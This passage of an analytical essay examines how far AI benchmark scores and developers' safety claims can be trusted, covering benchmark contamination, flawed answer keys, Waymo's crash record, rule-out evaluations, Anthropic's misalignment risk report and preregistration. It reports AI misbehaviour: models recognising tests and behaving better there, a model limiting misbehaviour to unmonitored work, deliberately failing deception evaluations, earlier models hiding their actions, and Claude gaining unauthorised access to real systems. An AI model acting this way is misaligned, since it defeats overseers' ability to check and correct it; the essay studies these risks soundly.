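The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer would score at most 83.6%. Yet *SLR-Eval* puts agents' success rate at 97% by September 2026, which would require passing at least 67 of them. Some of the 82 may just be very hard, and an agent may sometimes guess the name that a test requires, but it may also remember the answer.

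OpenAI had evidence of such memory. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, which required an unmentioned parameter called edit_only, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the wording of one task and its exact fix when given little more than the task's ID.

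On balance, OpenAI's decision to drop the suite looks more justified than convenient, although a developer retiring a benchmark on which its progress has slowed gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI also audited only tasks that its own model had trouble with, a method that finds graders that are too strict but misses those that are too lenient. However, it dropped the whole suite instead of using the audit to raise its score, and the evidence about memorised answers suggested that its own models' scores were too high.

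Other people still use the suite, but not always the same version. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, labels the suite "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers the 484 of the 500 tasks that work on Epoch's systems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025, as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, which typically require larger changes. OpenAI found some memorised material there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Scale AI took 276 of the tasks from the private code of start-ups. In its first results, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and about 15% of the private ones. OpenAI chose to report the public tasks, although the private result is more relevant to the bank with its payments code.

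SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both test software repair, so a general claim about that ability keeps much of its meaning across the two suites, but their scores can't form a single trend. A model that scores 80% on Verified and 50% on Pro, for example, hasn't become worse at repairing software.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it by asking experts around the world to submit questions in 2024. They sent a question to human reviewers only if the leading models of the time had failed to answer it. They later settled on 2,500 questions.

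Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to increase the share with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. If models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly, 95 sound questions remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, because the models' answers don't match the official ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%. Reviewers then have to catch them, but the exam's reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

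In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and FutureHouse objected that these hardly count as part of the Earth's matter. The exam's makers had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures needn't conflict, since specialists at the edge of a field often disagree about what the evidence shows.

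The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools. The two scores don't show a six-point rise in a month, because the models, questions and testing conditions all differ.

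Even a single model's scores on the original and revised exams would not be comparable. If 375 of the 2,500 questions have wrong official answers, a model that gets 70% of the sound questions right but matches only 5% of the wrong answers would score about 60% on the full exam. If the makers removed the faulty questions, its score would rise to 70% even though the model hadn't changed. If they also removed the easier sound questions, its score could fall below 60%. The way to connect the two sets is to test the same models on both, as METR did with its old and new tasks.

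Sources differ on the best score at release for the original Humanity's Last Exam. Understanding AI gives 13.4%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, while Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam in January 2025, give 8% on the full set. The figures differ because o3-mini could not read images, so it took only the text questions.

### Freelance projects and office work

Some benchmark makers draw their tasks from paid work, which has a clearer boundary than "reasoning" or "knowledge", but they still have to decide which work to include. Two suites from autumn 2025 reflect very different choices.

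For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy and chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses. Within each sector, these were the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. OpenAI notes that they did so privately, which makes leaks less likely. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. The suite leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on talking with other people, so its nursing tasks consist of writing documents and don't include looking after patients.

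*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) instead draws on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 of the categories used by Upwork, an online marketplace. Many involve video, architecture, product design or computer games. The average project took a person about 29 hours. Human graders decide whether a client would find the AI's files at least as good as the freelancer's. The index leaves out work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management.

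GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test paid work, but graders judged GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's on about 39% of GDPval tasks and under 2% of Remote Labor Index projects.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, or 6 of its 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index's makers keep nearly all the projects private, so memorization is a less likely explanation for the rise than it was for SWE-bench, and these scores are probably the closest to a single series among these cases. However, the makers reported the first figure and a developer announcing a product reported the second, so the comparison assumes that the graders were equally strict.

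The result supports the claim that, on a fixed set of freelance projects that needed no conversation with the client, graders found Claude Fable 5.2's work at least as good as the original freelancer's about four times in ten. It doesn't support the claim that AI can do 41% of remote work, because most remote workers are employees who answer messages, attend meetings and maintain the same code or accounts for years, and the index includes none of that.

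A 41% success rate doesn't even mean the model could have earned 41% of the money. The projects cost about $630 on average, but half of them cost $200 or less. If the 99 successes were all among the cheaper half, they would account for at most 13% of the total pay.

### What a score of 174 refers to

Unlike the Remote Labor Index score, a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is not a percentage. Epoch AI calculates it from the results of dozens of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

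The index uses the common scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is a close relative of the Rasch model. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b (C_m − D_b))).

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to be run on every benchmark, because two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

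Only the difference between C and D matters in this formula, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore had to fix the scale by convention, and it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Fable 5.2's score of 174 means that it is ahead of GPT-5 by somewhat more than GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmarks Epoch includes, but it doesn't correspond to any amount of work.

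When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting a new chart, and a developer gains little by doing well on a single test. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index is harder to interpret than METR's hours. Interpreting it also requires assuming that a single ability underlies all the scores. That was a good approximation in the 2023 and 2024 data that Krakauer analysed, but less so once reasoning models arrived. If a new model is much better at mathematics and no better at writing, its score will depend on how many of the benchmarks are mathematical.

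A high score also does not assure that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Some forecasters have tried to give the index a unit by converting its points into METR's hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these conversions with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

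The gap is too large to ignore, but the conversion may account for some of it, because it extends a relationship from models METR had measured to stronger ones it hadn't. The forecasters and the companies also count success on different work, though both report hours of human work at 80% success. METR's tasks were self-contained, and somebody had usually shown that a person could finish them. Employees bring an AI system whatever they are stuck on, and some of those problems may have no solution, an objection Naam also discusses.

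## Case reports of safety claims and the situations they cover

A score on a suite of freelance projects doesn't restrict which jobs people give the model. A driverless car company, by contrast, has to declare in advance where its cars may drive and under what conditions, so anyone who reads a claim about their safety can compare it with that written declaration.

### Where Waymo's cars are safe

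Engineers call these declared conditions an operational design domain. It can specify districts, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves a company's domain when it issues a permit for driverless cars.

By the end of June 2026, cars run by the American company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than "statistically comparable human drivers" and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

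The result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. In a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo started from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operated. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most, and raised the human crash rate to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police.

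These adjustments are sensible, but they change the result. Waymo has to report nearly every crash, while ordinary drivers don't. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes, of which the police hear about only 68, and Waymo's cars have 18 over the same distance. The reduction is 82% with the correction for unreported crashes and about 74% without it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's overall result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San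 Francisco. If Waymo moved most of its fleet to San Francisco, its average advantage would probably shrink even though the cars hadn't changed.

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May, and had gradually resumed them from late July.

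The 82% figure could be correct and still show very little about safety on freeways. If Waymo used the 2025 method again, the figure excludes freeways. Even if it includes them, good results on streets could hide bad ones on freeways. Suppose that 260 million of the miles were on streets, where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and 10 million were on freeways, where they have 1. Human drivers would then have 1,050 crashes over the whole distance, and an 82% reduction would leave 189. Waymo could have had 159 of those on streets and 30 on freeways, three times the 10 that human drivers would have there.

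The November incidents wouldn't have appeared in the crash figures, since Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The crash figures count injuries, whereas the DMV was judging whether the cars recognise a dangerous situation. A map of permitted roads doesn't show whether they can, because a construction crew can turn a permitted road into one the car can't handle, and the car has to notice that it has left its domain. The DMV's restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

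After the ban, Waymo can still cite its record on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Its claim is now narrower, as a developer's is after dropping failed tasks from a suite. But the regulator imposed Waymo's change publicly, and the cars stopped taking passengers on freeways. When a developer drops database faults from a software suite, customers still use the model to fix databases.

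Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, raises a problem that a declared domain doesn't solve. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles came from versions that no longer exist. Remote staff also help cars that run into trouble, so the record reflects the cars and staff together.

### How developers rule out a dangerous ability

The developer of a general-purpose language model may try to show that the model is incapable of certain kinds of harm, instead of limiting where it can be used. The leading developers have safety frameworks that name the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. A rule-out evaluation under such a framework starts from a threshold written in ordinary words. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are easier to run and grade than the real tasks, and sets a pass mark. If the model scores below the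 mark, the developer infers that it is also below the threshold.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its tests of the model. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A test cannot cover a whole job, so Anthropic used research engineering tasks as proxies, such as making low-level code run faster on a chip. For that task, it set one mark at a 300-fold speed-up, which it judged equivalent to about 40 hours of an expert's work.

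In a rule-out evaluation, failing the proxies shows that a model can't do the researcher's job only if any model that could do the job would also pass them. Passing the proxies needn't show that a model can do the job. A model that passes may still be far from the threshold, but the developer can no longer use the proxy results to argue that it is below the threshold. A capability suite needs something closer to the opposite, because its users want success on the tasks to mean success at the job.

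Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the proxies 90% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If this model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 3%. If the testers' prompts are so poor that a capable model would pass only half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 12%. If models with and without the ability both pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

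Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that last stage on most of Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold, and according to the system card, these tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the threshold out. On the code task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new harness, more than twice its result with the standard one. Testing with only the standard harness would have put the model below the 300-fold mark.

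The claim then rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey had the advantage that people who know the job judged it directly instead of through a proxy. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, the zero-failure bound would allow for up to about 17% of their colleagues to disagree.

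Anthropic also made the broader claim that month that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a system card is good evidence of which tests a developer says it ran and how, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

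Developers can change thresholds as well as tests. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. One criterion for research is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress from before AI assistance. That is hard to measure because there is no identical company working without AI for comparison. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data for this review. Two well-informed groups can evidently agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words.

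### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users don't want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low for the company's models as of 15 July, including one it had not released. The report considers a model that has powerful tools inside an organisation and uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

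It lists eight ways this could happen. A model might do poor work on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It might plant flaws in code or training data to benefit later models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also interfere with other AI developers or governments.

No task suite could test all of that, so Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims with different kinds of evidence. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around checks on their behaviour without leaving signs. Much of the rest depends on this, because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen evidence of serious misalignment if there were any.

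The report gives four reasons for thinking its models are not severely misaligned across most situations: earlier models with similar training were not severely misaligned, the results were easy to notice when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the actual training was unlikely to produce a severely misaligned model, and tests of the finished models found no sign of severe misalignment. A model that could hide its aims well would weaken at least the first and last of these reasons.

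Another claim is that Anthropic's list of dangers is complete enough. The same question applies to the hundred tasks in a software suite, but missing a type of software fault would make a developer's results somewhat less accurate, while missing a route to catastrophe could undermine Anthropic's whole conclusion. In the report, Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its case, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

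Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

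Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Someone can consistently accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. A bank manager may believe that a trainee hasn't stolen anything because the trainee doesn't have the keys, even if the audit was poor. That reason no longer holds once the trainee gets the keys. Similarly, if limited ability is the main reason to think that a model is safe, the reason gets weaker with each more capable model. It also needs its own evaluations to rule out the relevant abilities, and the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 show how soon such evaluations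 can stop being informative.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring. Anthropic had said publicly that an automated monitor read roughly half of the text its agents processed, and that staff then checked about 50 suspicious cases a week. It kept details of particular weaknesses private so that they wouldn't end up in search results or training data. That precaution was reasonable, but it gave outsiders too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

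Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts and that staff would catch at least one in time. This conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being visible to the monitor, and the monitor detects half of the attempts it sees, the chance of catching at least one attempt in ten is about 94%. If the monitor detects only a tenth of the attempts it sees, the chance falls to 40%. These calculations assume that the attempts are spread at random across monitored and unmonitored work. A model that could identify the unmonitored half could make all ten attempts there.

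### Ten failures and alignment in general

The first danger on Anthropic's list was that models might do poor safety research. Some models already do safety research, and they do it well by the available measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, all of which public benchmarks already measured. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The agents proposed training methods and data that would improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

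The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement also carried over to a held-out benchmark, to audits that used longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

This is strong evidence about the ten failures, especially because of the held-back benchmark. The comparison with people is less decisive because the humans couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, while an agent given a human idea used it as the first step of a search. People might have done better if they could have revised too.

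The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the study concludes that automating research on such failures may soon be practical. This is a much smaller claim than "AI can now solve alignment." Somebody had already worked out how to measure all ten failures, which may not be true of many others. A held-out test of deception shows whether the improvement extends to other cases of deception, but it gives little information about failures that nobody has listed.

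The ten are still useful as examples of what "aligned" means. A model that deceives its users isn't aligned, so a bad result on any of them would count against the general claim. Good results on all ten wouldn't establish that claim, for the same reason that passing the proxies doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's whole job.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more worrying way for the general claim to fail. It argues that AI agents doing the research could mislead people even if they aren't sabotaging the work. Alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether a collection of evidence shows that the next model is safe. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a misaligned model. The ten failures mostly avoid this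 problem because each one comes with a score, so success on them is weak evidence that agents would do well on the vaguer work.

### Tests that a model recognises

All these results depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use. Capability tests depend on this too, but a capable model usually has no reason to do worse when it notices it is being graded, whereas a misaligned model might have a reason to behave better.

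Suppose a model does something harmful in a share r of real situations, and recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see harm at a rate of

(1 − q) × r.

If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 1%. If it passes 300 tests, only about 30 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. The testers don't know which 30 these are. If the model recognises every test, no number of passed tests can limit its failure rate outside testing.

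In principle, testers could estimate q and correct for it. Models sometimes write that they think they are in an evaluation, and researchers can count those remarks. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In an audit on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic found such remarks in some runs and chose its main examples from runs without them. It said that this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition, and that a simulated deployment never perfectly copies a real one. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment's results.

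Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

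These incidents contradict a claim that Claude never breaks into real systems, because the systems were real whatever the instructions said. A developer could fairly defend the model's aims by replying that it was following a hacking test's instructions to attack a simulated target, and that the incidents don't show what it would do if it knew the systems were real. The model also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the incidents are weaker evidence about those products.

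Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to support a "never" claim even with complete records. Its first search scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access and contained a fourth. Its second search scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, though it still depends on the scan flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging them correctly.

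### Whether several weak arguments can make a strong one

Developers can reasonably reply to these criticisms that they don't rely on any single test. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with limited release, Anthropic combined precautions in training with alignment tests, internal monitoring and security controls. It admitted that the model was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. It still judged that this didn't significantly raise the risk of serious harm.

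Several kinds of evidence can together support a claim that none could support alone. Suppose a dangerous model would get past each of three checks one time in five. If the checks fail independently, it gets past all three less than 1% of the time. Doctors and accountants use different methods to look for the same problem for this reason. But a combination of sound steps isn't always sound, as Reynolds argues about chains of inferences. If the same skill at hiding gets the model past all three checks, it will still get through one time in five, and adding a fourth check that the same skill defeats won't help.

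Anthropic's report therefore depends heavily on its claim about covert capabilities. If models can't hide misbehaviour well, the checks are more likely to fail for different reasons, so their agreement is informative. The Mythos Preview update similarly assumes that the model's ability to deceive wasn't strong enough to invalidate the evidence. A developer could support this assumption by asking models to deceive the monitors and measuring how often they succeed. But that is another rule-out evaluation, and a model hiding its ability to deceive would be especially likely to fail it on purpose.

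Records of real use are the best partial answer, since a model at work has less reason to think that it is in a test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, which let the company see how the model behaved outside evaluations. Waymo's case also rests on real use, but a crash is unlikely to go unrecorded because it leaves damage, a police report and often an insurance claim. If a model quietly did second-rate safety research for a year, the company using it might attribute the poor results to the difficulty of the research.

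## How well advance commitments and outside control prevent selection

Anthropic chose the proxy tasks and pass marks for its own models, and OpenAI decided when to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. Both may have chosen well, but readers would have to take less on trust if the companies had committed to their choices before seeing any results, or had let someone else choose. The best evidence about advance commitments comes from drug trials, because medical researchers have made them for decades.

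### Naming the outcome before the trial

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes. If the drug does nothing and the investigators measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is still about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck. Investigators who pick their main outcome afterwards can report that one. Preregistration removes this choice by having investigators record their main outcome in a dated registry before they have results, so readers can check whether it changed.

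In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

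Registration and date coincide exactly in this sample, so other changes around 2000 might explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The 12 unused benefits make it plausible that registration contributed, though Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it caused the change.

Some psychology journals go further with registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis held up in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

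Preregistration has a weaker record when the journal hasn't promised to publish the study whatever it finds. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, but their share of positive results was not clearly lower. The journal's early decision may therefore matter more than the researcher's plan.

A plan also does little to prevent selection if nobody compares it with the finished paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any changes to their planned outcomes, but 58 of the trials departed from their plans without the required explanation. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes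 without declaring them. The COMPare team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. These figures count undeclared changes whatever their motive or effect, so they don't mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion.

### Preregistered tests of AI models

AI research venues did not require preregistration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Some researchers preregister anyway. The test of legal research tools that Reynolds cites was one early example, and several more have appeared in 2026.

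*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a preregistration template in which researchers commit to exact model versions, settings and prompts, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from those they thought of later.

Disclosure of pilot tests is the hardest part to enforce. Nobody can secretly run a five-year heart trial and then register it, but an AI experiment may take only an afternoon. The experiment in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cost under $5 in computing, so someone could run twenty versions for $100 and register the one that worked. Its researchers disclosed that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks when they registered. A less candid team could have left that out, and the registration date would have been the same.

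One solution is to register a test for a model that hasn't been released yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the datasets, the configurations and the rules for excluding data. The first eligible model released after that date, Grok 4.20, provided the main test, and five later models served as follow-ups. This works well for outside researchers, but a developer could still evade the restriction because it can test its own models long before releasing them.

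In the finished studies, plans often went wrong for ordinary reasons. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, planned to apply a detailed second scoring to every response in the main run and to exclude pilot data from the analysis. It scored only 245 of the 3,600 main responses this way, and 540 of the 785 scores it analysed came from a pilot. It also skipped a planned check of the scoring against physicians' judgments. For *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), somebody uploaded an old draft of the plan to the registry by mistake.

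Readers know all this because the researchers reported it. Without a registered plan, the 785 scores in *IatroBench* would have looked like the sample originally planned.

An advance plan can also leave room for selection if some scoring rules are set after the answers are collected. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test, counts a hypothesis as supported only if it passes in two complete runs. But for one group of questions, it will collect the models' answers first and register the scoring rules later, before scoring begins. Someone could read the answers in between and write rules to suit them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoided this by fixing its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before the main run. It relies on the project's version history to expose any later edits, but the owner of a repository can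 rewrite its history, so this evidence is convincing only if an outsider holds a copy.

### FrontierMath and its hidden problems

A developer can follow a registered plan perfectly and still have trained its model on the test. Sealed test sets are meant to prevent that. FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how much protection sealing can provide and what its drawbacks are.

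Epoch introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its unpublished problems, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known. A contractor for Epoch made this complaint public on the forum LessWrong.

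According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

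So when OpenAI announced its 25% score on FrontierMath, the safeguard was a promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, as The Decoder reported. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have given its version more computing, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that the two scores may also have come from different sets of 180 and 290 problems.

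In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. It made two public. OpenAI could see 28 of the other 48, with solutions, while Epoch kept 20 entirely to itself. This allows a direct test of whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds back the solutions |
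|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and in Tier 4 the model did better on the problems its developer had never seen. This is reassuring, but the held-back sets are small. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to 25, so access could have raised the score substantially without producing a statistically significant difference.

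Outsiders couldn't check the FrontierMath problems because they were kept private, and many contained errors. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch then began its own audit. Epoch used two AI models to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. In June 2026 it announced errors in 42% of all the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 Tier 4 problems as corrected and 7 as removed, leaving 43. A public benchmark with that many errors would probably have attracted complaints much sooner.

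Epoch handled the correction well in most respects. It reviewed the whole benchmark, not just one model's failures, and kept the old version and its scores available. It was less even-handed in an earlier repair, in January 2026. After fixing the wording of one Tier 4 problem, Epoch retested only the models that had already scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain credit for it. With 48 problems, each one accounts for about two percentage points of a model's score.

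By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, which matches 40 of the 41 non-public problems. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score at launch had been about 5%. The two scores come from different versions, but corrections to 19 of the 50 problems can't explain most of the rise. Access to the solutions can't explain most of it either, because only OpenAI had that access and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still reached 90.2%.

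### Who gets to see the ARC-AGI puzzles

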